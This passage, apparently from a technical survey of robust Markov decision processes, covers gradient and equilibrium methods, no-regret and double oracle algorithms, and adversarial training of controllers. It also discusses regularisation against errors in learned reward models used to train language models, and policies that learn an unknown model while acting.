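Kitamura and colleagues give two conditions, either of which is enough for the gradient method to reach the optimum if every state has a positive starting probability. One is that every policy has only one worst transition model. The rewards may still be uncertain, and several reward functions may tie for worst, because the return is linear in the rewards when the transition probabilities are fixed. A policy where the method gets stuck is therefore optimal for a single reward function, which is an average of the tied ones.

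The alternative condition is that, for every policy, one of its worst models gives the lowest value to every action in every state. An action that looks better under this model then looks better under all the worst models, so they never require opposite changes to the policy. Sa-rectangular sets and factor models meet this condition if the rewards do not depend on the next state.

Neither condition helps much with coupled sets. For a list of simulators, *Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* points out that if each policy has a unique worst model, the problem reduces to an ordinary MDP. As the policy changes gradually, the worst simulator can switch only at a policy where two simulators tie. Uniqueness rules out ties, so the same simulator must be the worst for all policies.

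If the uncertainty set U is convex, the worst model can be made unique by adding a penalty to the adversary's objective for moving away from the estimated model P̂, for example (λ/2)‖P − P̂‖². This works for large enough λ, even when the set couples the states. But the program then maximises the penalised value instead of the worst-case return. If every model in U is within D of P̂, the penalised value can exceed the true worst-case return by up to λD²/2, so a penalty large enough to make the worst model unique may also remove much of the protection against bad models.

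Where a condition does hold, the proven convergence rate is slow. The bound on the number of steps contains the factor (1 − γ)⁻¹⁸, which is 10¹⁸ for γ = 0.9. The bound also grows with the fourth power of 1/μ, where μ is the smallest starting probability of any state.

The requirement on the starting distribution creates a problem when the set is coupled, because training from a distribution that covers all the states can change which policy is best. A compromise is to mix a little of the uniform distribution into the actual starting distribution. If returns lie between 0 and 10, giving the uniform distribution a weight of 1 per cent changes any policy's guarantee by at most 0.1, so the best policy for the mixture has a guarantee within 0.2 of the best achievable from the actual start. With 100 states, however, μ may then be as low as 0.0001.

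### Gradient methods for rectangular sets

For rectangular sets, dynamic programming finds the optimal policy, so gradient methods are useful mainly for their speed on large problems, where the minimisation in each state can take a lot of computation. A double-loop method finds a nearly worst model before each policy step. A single-loop method avoids this search by alternating small steps on the policy and the model, but it may compute the policy gradient from a model that is far from the worst.

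Kitamura and colleagues prove that the subgradient method with exact worst models converges globally for sa-rectangular sets and factor models. They leave the s-rectangular case open but expect the same result to hold. *Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* suggests a way to prove it for convex s-rectangular sets.

The guaranteed rates favour dynamic programming. With γ = 0.9, value iteration needs about 22 more sweeps to reduce the error tenfold, while the bound on the subgradient method's steps grows 10,000-fold. Actual running times can differ greatly from these bounds. When Li and colleagues evaluated fixed policies over s-rectangular sets with 400 states, their deterministic search took 1,120 seconds and an earlier projected gradient method took 5,328 seconds. The earlier method's bound was more than 10¹⁸ steps even with 100 states, so they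 stopped it when the values barely changed.

### Checks before using the policy

A single run can end at a local optimum, so the program should start from several policies and keep the best policy from any round of any run. The proven rates apply to the best or average round, and the last round can be worse.

One of the starting points should be the policy from the rectangular extension. In the toll example, the extension lets the adversary choose separately for each state which side is exposed, but action 1 still never leads to the toll state. Dynamic programming over the extension therefore finds the policy with cost 0.1, which gradient steps from the bad policy never reach. In the shared-parameter example, the extension gives y = 1, and gradient ascent from there reaches the hedge. Including this starting point and keeping the best policy found also ensures that the final guarantee is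 no lower than that of the first repair. More restarts make a bad local optimum less likely, but only an upper bound on what any policy can guarantee could rule one out.

A rough search is good enough to choose a direction, but the guarantee reported for the final policy should come from an exact evaluation wherever one is possible. With one or two unknowns, the program should check values inside the range as well as the endpoints. In the instance with states A to E, checking only the endpoints would give the best policy from A a guarantee of 0.083 instead of 0.073. Where an exact evaluation isn't possible, the program can still report the value over the rectangular extension.

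The starting distribution is worth testing separately, because the gradient weights each state by how often it is visited when the process starts from that distribution. The hedge in the shared-parameter example is optimal if the process starts in s₁ half the time. If the true frequency is different, the hedge's guarantee changes as follows.

| Probability of starting in s₁ | Guarantee of the hedge | Best possible guarantee |
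|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | −0.05 | 0.15 |

When the frequency is above two thirds, the hedge is worse than the greedy policy, which guarantees 0 at every frequency. If the frequency is uncertain, we can include it in the uncertainty set as a transition probability out of an added initial state. If it can be anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6, the hedge guarantees 0.10, while taking action 1 in s₁ with probability 0.6 guarantees 0.16.

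## Third repair: computing an equilibrium between policy and adversary

Gradient ascent gives no upper bound on what a policy can guarantee. Reversing the order of play provides one, so that the adversary commits to a model first and the decision maker then chooses the best policy for it. If both orders give the same value, a robust policy and a worst model form an equilibrium, and a program can search for both together.

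### When the order of play does not matter

The player who moves second can adapt to the other's choice, so

max over π of min over P of R(π, P) ≤ min over P of max over π of R(π, P).

The left side is the best worst-case return, and the right side is the lowest optimal return over the models in U. Strong duality means that the two are equal. Grand-Clément proves that, for stationary policies and a closed set of models, it holds exactly when some policy π* and some model P* are best responses to each other. One direction takes a single line. Writing F(π) for the worst-case return again, such a pair satisfies

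max over π of F(π) ≥ F(π*) = R(π*, P*) = max over π of R(π, P*) ≥ min over P of max over π of R(π, P).

Together with the first inequality, this makes all the terms equal. Conversely, if a policy has the best guarantee and a model has the lowest optimal return, the policy's return under that model lies between these two values. The values are equal, so the policy and the model are best responses to each other.

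Strong duality also means that memory cannot raise the guarantee. Under a single known model, the best stationary policy does as well as any policy with memory, so the right side bounds the guarantee for both kinds of policy.

In the instance with states A to E, starting from A, the worst model for always taking action 2 in B was p = ¾, and this policy is also optimal for p = ¾. The two are mutual best responses, so we know, without checking any other policy, that the guarantee of 7/96 is the best possible. The set in this instance is not rectangular, so an equilibrium can exist without rectangularity.

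### Why convex s-rectangular sets have an equilibrium

The standard minimax theorem lets us swap the maximum over policies and the minimum over models if the return is concave in the policy and convex in the model. The return is generally neither, because the probabilities of successive steps multiply. For example, if the policy in the instance above always takes action 1 in B, its return from A is ⅙(1 − ½p − p²), which is concave in p.

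The proof for convex s-rectangular sets applies the theorem to one state at a time. For fixed values v, the one-step expression

Σₐ π(a | s) Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) [ r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′) ]

is linear in the action probabilities and linear in the transition probabilities out of s. Its max-min and min-max are therefore equal in every state. The robust Bellman equation and the same equation with the order reversed then have the same solution, v*.

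In each state, let π* attain the max-min and P* attain the min-max. When v* gives the value of the next state, no action does better against P* than the choice made by π*. So v* solves the ordinary Bellman equation for P*, and π* is optimal for that model. In the same way, no transition probabilities that U allows in any state give π* a lower value than those of P*. Rectangularity ensures that the transition probabilities chosen separately in each state form one model in U.

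The convexity of the uncertainty set also matters. In the three-state example with γ = ½, suppose p can only be 0 or 1. A decision maker who knows p can get a return of ⅔, but the best stationary policy, which chooses by a fair coin toss, guarantees only ⅓. If p can also take any value in between, the adversary can commit to p = ½, and even a decision maker who knows p can get only ⅓. Grand-Clément notes that sa-rectangular sets need not be convex.

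### The best policy for the worst model may not be robust

In the shared-parameter example with the even start, the optimal return for a known p is

(1 − p + max{0, 2p − 1}) / 2.

Its lowest value is ¼, at p = ½. The hedge also guarantees ¼, so strong duality holds, and the hedge and p = ½ are best responses to each other.

However, finding the worst model and then simply planning for it would be a mistake. At p = ½, both actions in s₁ earn 0 on average, so every y is optimal. Most planning programs return a policy that never randomises, so y is 1 or 0, and either choice guarantees 0. A small rounding error in p only affects which of these two policies the program returns. Strong duality ensures that the robust policy is among the optimal policies for the worst model, but does not determine which one it is.

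Optimal returns still provide upper bounds for checking a policy found another way, as they did for the rectangular extension. Suppose gradient ascent has stopped at y = 0.6, which guarantees 0.20. Solving the ordinary problem for p = 0.4 gives 0.30, so the policy's guarantee is at most 0.10 below the best possible. Solving it for p = 0.5 gives 0.25, which reduces the maximum gap to 0.05. The check requires the policy's exact worst-case return, or a lower bound on it, but the model can come from any source, even a guess.

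### When the bound stays too high

If p can only be 0 or 1, the optimal return is ½ under each model. The best guarantee is still ¼, because the return is linear in p and already had its minimum at an endpoint, so neither model alone brings the optimal return down to the best guarantee.

A gap can remain even if U is convex. Suppose a decision maker sends a parcel along one of two routes, each of which allows two attempts. Each attempt fails with probability p on route 1 and 1 − p on route 2, where p can be anything from 0 to 1. A delivered parcel earns 1, and we ignore discounting. The expected return is 1 − p² on route 1 and 1 − (1 − p)² on route 2. If p is known, the better route returns at least ¾, with the minimum at p = ½. But a decision maker who does not know p can guarantee only ½, by choosing the route with a fair coin toss. The first and second attempts are different states that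 share p, so U is not rectangular, and the problem has no equilibrium between a policy and a single model.

We can lower the bound by letting the adversary draw the model at random. If p is 0 or 1 with equal probability, each route delivers half of the parcels on average, so no policy averages more than ½. A policy's worst-case return is never higher than any weighted average of its returns across models, so ½ is an upper bound on the return any policy can guarantee.

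If the list of models is finite and policies may randomise and use memory, some set of weights closes the gap. *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning* (2023) derives this by treating each policy as a lottery over deterministic policies, which makes the expected return linear in the lottery and in the weights. The paper leaves open whether the result extends to uncountable families of priors. *Generalised Entropy MDPs and Minimax Regret* (2014) states that when the game has a value, some equalising policy is optimal for a suitable prior. The coin toss is an equalising policy because it earns ½ whether p is 0 or 1.

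These tighter bounds can take a lot of computation, because finding the best average return over several models is the same intractable problem that Tirinzoni and co-authors faced.

### Learning from all the earlier models

Alternating best responses cycle in the shared-parameter example because each new policy responds only to the latest model. No-regret methods take all the earlier models into account. The regret after T rounds is the average return that the best fixed policy would have earned against the models so far, minus the average return the method earned. A method is no-regret if its regret shrinks to zero as T grows, whatever the models are.

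The algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with any policy π₁.
2. In round t, find a model Pₜ that is worst for πₜ.
3. Choose πₜ₊₁ by a no-regret rule, using the models P₁ to Pₜ.
4. After T rounds, draw one of the policies π₁ to π_T at random and follow it for the whole run.

If the regret is ε, then

(1/T) Σₜ F(πₜ) = (1/T) Σₜ R(πₜ, Pₜ) = max over π of (1/T) Σₜ R(π, Pₜ) − ε ≥ max over π of F(π) − ε.

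The first equality holds because Pₜ is worst for πₜ, and the inequality holds because no policy earns less than its worst-case return. The random draw guarantees at least the average on the left, so its guarantee is within ε of the best one. At least one policy from the run also guarantees that average by itself, but it need not be the last one.

Projected gradient ascent is a no-regret rule when the return is concave in the action probabilities. In the shared-parameter example with x = 1, the slope in y is between −½ and ½, and a suitable step length keeps regret to at most 1/(2√T), or 0.05 after 100 rounds. With moves of 0.2, gradient ascent eventually alternated between y = 0.6 and y = 0.4. Picking one of these two values at random is the same as tossing a fair coin between the actions in s₁, so it guarantees a return of ¼ instead of 0.20.

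For longer processes, *Solving Robust MDPs through No-Regret Dynamics* (Guha, 2023) uses a rule called follow the perturbed leader. The rule adds random noise to the total return under all earlier models and picks the policy that maximises the result. Guha states that, apart from errors in the two optimisation steps, the average shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√T for any convex uncertainty set. Small grid-world experiments in the paper show roughly this rate.

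But convexity alone is not enough, because finding the worst model can be NP-hard for convex sets that couple the states. Guha computes both players' moves by gradient steps and argues that the functions involved have no bad local optima. The toll example is a counterexample for the policy. Suppose its two models have appeared equally often. Always taking action 2 has an average cost of 0.505. Taking action 1 with a small probability ε on one side raises the average by about 3.6ε, so gradient steps leave the policy unchanged, although always taking action 1 would cost only 0.1.

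The noise causes another difficulty if the adversary sees each pick. In the shared-parameter example, the total return is linear in y, so the rule always picks y = 0 or y = 1. The adversary can then hold the return to 0 in every round, while y = ½ would have earned ¼ each time, so the regret never shrinks. The adversary therefore has to respond to the distribution of possible picks, not to the pick itself. *Online Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Adversarially Chosen Transition Probability Distributions* (2013) avoids the problem by assuming an oblivious adversary, whose choices do not react to the learner's.

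The final lottery over policies is unnecessary if the transition probabilities are known and only the rewards are uncertain, because a single stationary policy then has the same return. This policy is found by averaging the occupancy measures over the lottery, and in each state it takes actions in proportion to their averaged visits. For example, suppose the lottery picks between two policies with equal probability. One makes 0.9 discounted visits to a state and always takes action 1 there, while the other makes 0.1 visits and always takes action 2. The single policy takes action 1 there with probability 0.9, whereas averaging the action probabilities would give 0.5. If the transition probabilities are uncertain, the numbers of visits depend on the model, so one stationary policy usually cannot match the lottery under every model.

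### Growing lists of policies and models

The double oracle method keeps a short list of policies and a short list of models. In each round, it solves the small game between the two lists, which gives the best random mixture for each player. It then finds each player's best response to the other's mixture among all policies and all models, and adds these responses to the lists. It stops when neither response gives its player a better result than the mixture from the small game. McMahan, Gordon and Blum proposed this method in 2003, in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary*, for a robot that plans a path while an adversary decides where to place sensors.

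In the shared-parameter example with x = 1, the method can start from y = 1 and p = 1.

| Round | Policies | Models | Guarantee of the policy mixture | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | y = 1 | p = 1 | 0 | ½ |
| 2 | y = 1, y = 0 | p = 1 | 0 | ½ |
| 3 | y = 1, y = 0 | p = 1, p = 0 | ¼ | ¼ |

The upper bound is the highest return that any policy can earn against the current mixture of models. In the third round, both players play their two options with equal probability, the upper and lower bounds are equal, and the method stops.

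The method always ends if both players have finitely many options, as *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Moving Target Defense* (2019) notes, but it may take a very long time. With 30 states and two actions, there are about a billion deterministic stationary policies. *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (2024) constructs games in which the number of rounds grows exponentially, including one where both players observe everything. In practice, people stop early. *Robust Reinforcement Learning Under Minimax Regret for Green Security* (2021), which plans patrols against attackers whose behaviour is uncertain, caps the method at ten rounds.

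Stopping early is safe if the best responses are exact, because the two bounds show how much the policy could still improve. In large problems, however, reinforcement learning has to find the best responses. *Game-Theoretic Robust Reinforcement Learning Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations* (2023) describes this version, called policy space response oracles. A learned policy may earn less than the true best response, which makes the upper bound too low, and a learned adversary may miss the worst case, which makes the guarantee too high. Both errors make the remaining gap look smaller than it is.

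### Anticipating the adversary's response

Robust adversarial reinforcement learning usually uses gradient steps to train one neural network as the policy and another as an adversary that disturbs the environment. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training*, argue that this treats the players as if they moved at the same time. But the engineer fixes the policy before the environment tests it. With neural networks, the order of moves can matter because the return is generally neither concave in the policy's parameters nor convex in the adversary's.

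In their leader-follower method, the policy's gradient includes the effect of the adversary's response. If θ and ψ are the parameters of the policy and the adversary, and f is the return, the policy follows

df/dθ = ∂f/∂θ + (dψ/dθ) ∂f/∂ψ.

For example, let f = 2θψ + ψ². The adversary's best response is ψ = −θ, so the worst-case return is −θ² and the best θ is 0. Suppose both parameters are 1. The ordinary gradient ∂f/∂θ is 2, which would move θ further from 0. The adversary's best response changes by −1 for each unit of θ, and ∂f/∂ψ is 4, so the full gradient is 2 + (−1)(4) = −2, which moves θ towards 0.

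If the adversary has already reached an unconstrained best response, ∂f/∂ψ is 0, so the correction is also 0, consistent with Danskin's theorem. The correction therefore helps mainly when the adversary has not yet reached its best response or has a different objective.

Huang and colleagues change the adversary's objective, because an adversary that only minimises the return may create an environment that no policy can handle, from which the policy learns nothing. They also reward the adversary for environments in which a separately trained policy does well. When the two goals are weighted equally, the adversary maximises regret, the difference between the best achievable return and the policy's own. They report more stable training in robot control and highway merging, but a policy trained this way no longer maximises its worst-case return.

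The method has only a local guarantee, so it can get stuck as gradient ascent does. It also needs second derivatives, which take a lot of computation for large networks, and computing dψ/dθ requires dividing by the adversary's own second derivative. In the shared-parameter example that derivative is 0, because the return is linear in p. Huang and colleagues add a constant to make the division possible, but as the constant grows, the method approaches ordinary policy gradient.

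### Uncertain rewards

All these problems become easier if the transition probabilities are known and only the rewards are uncertain. The return is then

R(π, r) = Σₛ,ₐ d(s, a) r(s, a),

where d is the policy's occupancy measure and r(s, a) is the expected reward. The possible occupancy measures form a polytope, because they only have to satisfy the linear equations for the flow of visits. For a fixed r, the return is linear in d. The worst-case return is a minimum of linear functions and therefore concave in d, even if one unknown affects the rewards in many states.

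The minimax theorem now applies directly. Grand-Clément shows that strong duality holds for every closed, bounded and convex set of rewards, rectangular or not. For a finite list r₁, …, r_K, the best policy comes from a linear program:

maximise t
subject to t ≤ Σₛ,ₐ d(s, a) rᵢ(s, a) for every i,
Σₐ d(s′, a) = ρ(s′) + γ Σₛ,ₐ P(s′ | s, a) d(s, a) for every s′, with all d(s, a) ≥ 0.

The policy takes each action with probability proportional to d(s, a). The program tracks the total over all states, so it finds hedges that the robust greedy step misses. We can restate the shared-parameter example with known transition probabilities and the same expected rewards, which are 1 − p and −1 for the two actions in s₀, and 0 and 2p − 1 for the two in s₁. From the even start, the program then returns x = 1 and y = ½, with a guarantee of ¼. There is still no uniformly optimal policy, so the answer depends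 on the starting distribution.

No-regret and double oracle methods also benefit, because the average of several reward functions is itself a reward function, so ordinary planning can find the best response to a mixture. McMahan and co-authors found their approach at least ten times faster than solving the full linear program for their path-planning problem. *Online Markov Decision Processes with Non-oblivious Strategic Adversary* (Dinh, Mguni and colleagues, 2021) gives a method whose last policy, not only its average policy, approaches an equilibrium when the adversary follows a no-regret rule.

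A large neural network does not give direct access to d, and the return is not concave in its weights. *Connected Superlevel Set in (Deep) Reinforcement Learning* (2023) nevertheless proves the minimax equality for a class of neural network policies under adversarial rewards. The proof replaces concavity with the weaker property that any two policies whose returns exceed a given level are joined by a path of policies whose returns also exceed it. An equilibrium therefore exists, but a training method may fail to find it.

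### Regularisation as protection against wrong rewards

Regularisation means subtracting a penalty from the objective, often to keep a policy from becoming too extreme. For uncertain rewards, many such penalties are exactly what the adversary can take away. If the adversary may lower the rewards by any amounts δ(s, a) whose squares add up to at most β², then

min over δ of Σ d(s, a) [r(s, a) − δ(s, a)] = Σ d(s, a) r(s, a) − β‖d‖₂,

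because the most harmful δ points in the same direction as d. The penalty is larger if the policy concentrates its visits on a few actions. For a single decision between actions that earn 1 and 0.9, with β = 0.2, always taking the better action guarantees 0.80. Taking it with probability 0.69 guarantees 0.82.

Kumar and colleagues cite earlier work that used such occupancy penalties for reward errors linked across states. They also note that for some rectangular sets of transition models, the robust Bellman step equals an ordinary step with a regulariser.

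The usual penalty in training language models is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a reference policy π₀, the model before this stage of training. For a single prompt, treat each whole response as an action. With a penalty weight of τ,

τ KL(π ‖ π₀) = max { E_π[δ] : E_π₀[exp(δ/τ)] ≤ 1 }.

By Jensen's inequality, E_π[δ/τ − ln(π/π₀)] is at most ln E_π₀[exp(δ/τ)], which is at most 0 by the constraint. Equality holds for δ = τ ln(π/π₀). Maximising reward minus this penalty therefore maximises the worst-case reward when the adversary may lower rewards by any δ that satisfies the constraint. A response with probability q under π₀ can lose at most τ ln(1/q), so the constraint allows large reductions only for responses that are rare under π₀.

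This also shows how little protection a small penalty gives. Suppose an ordinary answer has reference probability 0.99 and a learned reward of 0.5, while a strange one has probability 0.01 and a learned reward of 1. With τ = 0.1, the penalised optimum gives the strange answer 60 per cent of the time. The adversary could lower that answer's reward by at most 0.46. If the answer is worthless, the error is 1, which is outside the set the penalty covers. τ would have to be at least 0.22 to cover it.

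### Learned reward models in language models

The strange answer is a small case of over-optimisation, in which a language model's responses score ever higher on a learned reward model while their real quality declines. Liu and co-authors (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, treat the reward model as the adversary's choice. Their objective can be written as

max over π of min over r of { E_π[r] − E_b[r] − τ KL(π ‖ π₀) + η L(r) }.

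Here L(r) measures how badly r fits the human comparisons between responses, and b is a fixed source of responses, such as the ones people preferred. The adversary chooses a reward function that makes the policy score poorly relative to b, but its objective includes a penalty for contradicting the data.

Swapping the order of play turns this into an ordinary training loss. For a fixed r, the best policy π_r is proportional to π₀ exp(r/τ), so r equals τ ln(π_r/π₀) plus a constant. Substituting this makes the constant cancel and leaves the adversary to minimise

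η L(r) − τ E_b[ln(π_r/π₀)].

The first term, expressed using π_r, is the loss of direct preference optimisation, a common method that trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. The second is an imitation term, which raises the probability of the responses from b. Their method therefore only adds an imitation term to an existing loss, and they report better results than with direct preference optimisation alone.

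The swap requires suitable convexity, but it avoids the trap in the shared-parameter example. With the divergence penalty, each reward function has only one optimal policy, so the best policy for the worst reward function must be the robust one. The guarantee still depends on the class of reward functions containing one close to what people want.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, in *Correlated Proxies* (2025), start from a different assumption, that the learned and true rewards are correlated under the reference policy. Scale both so that they have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 there, and let c be their correlation. The learned reward is then c times the true reward plus √(1 − c²) times an uncorrelated error. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a new policy can raise the average error by at most the square root of χ², the reference policy's average of (π/π₀ − 1)². Hence

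true reward ≥ [ learned reward − √((1 − c²) χ²) ] / c.

With c = 0.8 and a learned reward of 1, the true reward is at least 0.5 if χ² is 1, but the bound falls to −0.25 if χ² is 4. Laidlaw and co-authors therefore propose χ² as the penalty, computed from occupancy measures in longer processes. It increases much more than the Kullback–Leibler divergence when a rare response becomes common. For the policy that gives the strange answer 60 per cent of the time, χ² is about 35 and the Kullback–Leibler divergence is about 2.1.

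### Adversarial training of a linear system

Linear-quadratic control is a standard test case, because its equilibrium has an exact formula. Let the state x be a single number that changes according to

xₜ₊₁ = a xₜ + uₜ + wₜ,

where u is the controller's input and w is a disturbance. The controller minimises the sum of x² + u² − λw² over all steps, and the adversary maximises it. The price λ limits the disturbance, since a lower λ makes large disturbances cheaper for the adversary.

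The adversary can choose w afresh at every step, so the game can be solved by dynamic programming. If the cost from state x onwards is hx², each step is convex in u and, as long as λ > h, concave in w. The order of play therefore does not matter, and setting both derivatives to zero gives the Riccati equation of the game:

h = 1 + a²h / [1 + h(1 − 1/λ)].

For a = 1 and λ = 5, h is 1.72. The controller sets u = −0.72x, and the adversary sets w = 0.14x. Without a disturbance, the best controller would respond slightly less strongly, with u = −0.62x. At λ = 2, h equals λ, and for any smaller λ no controller can keep the worst-case cost finite.

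Suppose training starts with u = −0.3x. Without a disturbance, this controller is stable because the state shrinks by 30 per cent at each step. But with w = 0.3x, the state never shrinks, and every step adds (1 + 0.09 − 0.45)x² = 0.64x² to the cost. The total cost is infinite, so training the adversary against this controller pushes the system towards instability.

Training the controller can do the same. Against w = 0.6x, the adversary's penalty is 1.8x² per step, more than the controller's cost of x² for the state. The controller can then lower its total cost by keeping the state large, because this keeps the adversary's penalty large. With u = −0.6x, the state never shrinks and the controller's total cost falls without limit. This policy is a best response to a poor adversary, but it no longer stabilises the system.

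In *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Zhang, Hu and Başar showed that the usual alternating training can destabilise linear-quadratic systems if the initial controller is not robustly stable, that is, if some permitted adversary can make the cost infinite. Huang and colleagues cite such instability as one motive for their leader-follower method.

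Zhang, Hu and Başar's remedy is to start training from a robustly stable controller and use a double loop that solves the adversary's problem before each controller update. They prove that this converges to the optimal cost while the controller stays robustly stable throughout. In the example with λ = 5, a controller u = −kx is robustly stable if k is between 0.5 and about 1.27, so training could start from k = 0.6 but not from k = 0.3. For a real machine, finding a suitable starting controller may require a fairly good model of the system.

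## Fourth repair: policies that learn the model while acting

A controller that starts without a good model can learn one while it runs. The adversary's model stays fixed for the whole run, so every transition is evidence about that model. A stationary policy doesn't use this evidence, because it acts the same way on every visit to a state.

### What one observation is worth

In the three-state example, suppose p is either 0 or 1, so that in S one action always leads to G, the only state that earns a reward, and the other always leads to B. The best stationary policy, as before, tosses a fair coin in S. The process is back there every second step, so the coin toss guarantees

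½(γ + γ³ + γ⁵ + …) = γ / (2(1 − γ²)).

Grand-Clément compares this with a policy that tosses the coin only once. If the first move leads to G, the policy repeats the same action forever, and if it leads to B, the policy switches to the other action forever. The first visit to S is worth γ/2 on average, and every later one leads to G, so the return is

γ/2 + γ³ + γ⁵ + … = γ(½ + γ²/(1 − γ²)).

At γ = 0.9 the coin toss guarantees 2.37 and the learning policy 4.29. A decision maker who knew p would earn 4.74, and the difference of 0.45 is lost on the first try. No policy can guarantee more than 4.29, because if p is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the first try succeeds half the time whatever the policy does. Unlike the hedge in the shared-parameter example, the learning policy needs no commitment. The first move rules out one value of p, and recalculating the worst case with the remaining value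 leads to the same action the policy already prescribes.

### When p can be anything

The gain disappears if p may be any number from 0 to 1, because the adversary can then choose p = ½, where every policy earns 2.37. Learning helps by revealing which action is better, but at p = ½ the two are equally good. Strong duality implies that the gain also disappears for every convex s-rectangular set.

The learning policy is still the better choice here. After its first try, it sticks with whichever action the result favoured, so each later visit leads to G with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is never below one half. Its guarantee is therefore also 2.37, and it earns more than the coin toss for every p except ½. At p = 0.9 it earns 3.60. The two policies tie on the worst-case objective, so an algorithm that maximises only this objective may return either.

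Convexity removes the gain only if the set is also rectangular. In the parcel example from the previous section, each attempt fails with probability p on route 1 and 1 − p on route 2, and the best guarantee was ½. Suppose the decision maker may first send an empty box along route 1, with a single attempt. If the box arrives, the parcel follows it, and otherwise the parcel takes route 2. The parcel then arrives with probability

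(1 − p)(1 − p²) + p[1 − (1 − p)²] = 1 − p(1 − p),

which is at least ¾. No policy can guarantee more, because at p = ½ both routes deliver three quarters of the parcels. The adversary can still make the test uninformative by choosing p = ½, but at that value the parcel does fairly well on either route.

### Adding the history to the state

Dynamic programming needs a state that contains everything relevant to the next decision. We can always get one by treating the whole history as the state, which makes every policy stationary. But each visit to S can end in four ways (two actions, two next states), so the number of histories grows to 4ᵏ after k visits.

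Grand-Clément shows that some nearly optimal policy stops learning and becomes stationary after enough steps. The proof uses the fact that, if rewards lie between 0 and 1, everything after step H is worth at most γᴴ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 and a tolerance of 0.01, H is 66, which allows 33 visits to S and about 7 × 10¹⁹ possible histories of those visits.

Applying the robust greedy step to the enlarged state causes another problem, because the step minimises over p separately for each history. The adversary can choose p = 1 after one history and p = 0 two steps later, although the true p never changes. The policy could now learn p from its history, but the calculation treats anything it learns as liable to change. In the example with p equal to 0 or 1, the calculation therefore gives a coin toss at every visit and a result of 2.37.

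### Models that change during the run

For some problems that assumption is correct. If p can change at every step, the guarantee of the policy that tosses the coin once falls from 4.29 to 0.45, because after the first visit the adversary can make the policy's chosen action fail every time. Tossing the coin repeatedly still guarantees 2.37 and is optimal.

Grand-Clément distinguishes three adversaries of this kind by what they observe before choosing the next transition probabilities. The table lists which closed uncertainty sets guarantee that some stationary policy is optimal, for each of these adversaries and for the one that chooses once.

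| When the adversary chooses | Sets with a stationary optimum |
|---|---|
| Once, before the run | Convex s-rectangular sets, all sa-rectangular sets |
| At every step, after seeing the state and action | All sets |
| At every step, after seeing the state but not the action | All sets |
| At every step, before seeing the current state | All s-rectangular sets |

In the second and third rows, the best guarantee is what stationary policies achieve over the rectangular extension, with separate choices for each action in the second row. The extension is exact against an adversary that sees the state and may change the model, although it was an approximation when the model was fixed.

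The adversary in the last row must choose before it knows the current state. In the shared-parameter example, it must pick p without knowing whether the process started in s₀ or s₁, so the hedge still guarantees ¼. Over a longer run, however, an adversary that can change its choice can greatly reduce the return, even when the policy has no choices to make. Grand-Clément gives an example with two states and one action, where the process earns 1 whenever it stays in the same state. The adversary sets w, the probability that the next state is s₀, which is the same from both states. With γ = 0.9 and a start in s₀, the lowest return for a fixed w is 4.99. If the adversary instead alternates between w = 0 and w = 1, the process switches states at every step and the return is 0.

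Here the decision maker may also need to change behaviour over time. In another of his examples, with γ = ½, the best stationary policy guarantees 0.3, while a policy that takes action 1 with probability ⅝ at first and ½ afterwards guarantees 0.3125.

One has to decide whether the unknown is fixed before choosing a method. A motor's wiring is fixed for any run, but a joint's friction may be constant for an hour and drift over a month.

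### Finite lists of models

When the unknown is fixed and the list of models is finite, beliefs give a correct summary of the history. Such problems go by several names, including multi-model and hidden-model decision processes. Let the adversary draw model i with probability wᵢ, and let bᵢ be the probability of model i given what the policy has seen. After a move from s to s′ under action a, Bayes' rule multiplies each bᵢ by Pᵢ(s′ | s, a) and rescales the results to sum to one. The highest average return then satisfies an ordinary Bellman equation on pairs of a state and a belief:

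V(s, b) = maxₐ Σᵢ bᵢ Σₛ′ Pᵢ(s′ | s, a) [ r(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′, b′) ].

Here b′ is the updated belief. For any weights w, the solution gives an upper bound on what a policy can guarantee. By the minimax result in the previous section, the bound is exact for the weights that minimise it. The adversary chooses the weights once, at the start, so the model stays fixed throughout the calculation.

Suppose p in the three-state example is ¼ or ¾. One visit to S no longer reveals p, but each visit gives a hint. Reaching G with action 1 or B with action 2 favours p = ¾, and the other two results favour p = ¼. Let n be the number of hints for ¾ minus the number for ¼. With equal weights on the two models, the odds on p = ¾ are 3ⁿ to 1, so the policy can track n instead of the 4ᵏ histories. The best policy takes action 1 if n is positive and action 2 if it is negative, and tosses a coin if n is zero.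 By symmetry its expected return is the same under both models, so its average return is also its guarantee, and no policy has a higher guarantee.

At γ = 0.9 this policy guarantees 3.04. The repeated coin toss guarantees 2.37, and a decision maker who knew p would earn 3.55.

The example is easy because both actions are equally informative, so the policy never has to give up reward to learn, and because the belief reduces to a counter. With ten simulators, the belief has nine free numbers, and an action that earns little now may be the only one that tells two of the simulators apart. As we have seen, the problem is intractable in general, even with two models.

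### Learning to control a linear system

Linear control has a summary that stays small however long the run is. Rantzer (2020), in *Minimax Adaptive Control for a Finite Set of Linear Systems*, considers the system

xₜ₊₁ = A xₜ + B uₜ + wₜ,

with x, u, w and the price λ as in the linear-quadratic game of the previous section. The matrices (A, B) are one of finitely many known pairs, and the adversary now picks the pair as well as the disturbances. The method doesn't need a stabilising controller to start from.

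Since the adversary may choose any disturbance, any next state is possible under every pair. The pairs differ only in how large a disturbance it takes to explain what happened. For pair i, the total so far is

eᵢ = Σ_τ |x_τ₊₁ − Aᵢx_τ − Bᵢu_τ|².

The adversary incurs a penalty of λeᵢ at the end, so it will choose the pair with the smallest total. The unknown pair no longer appears in the dynamics, only in this final penalty. The current state and the totals eᵢ are therefore all the controller needs, and dynamic programming applies to them.

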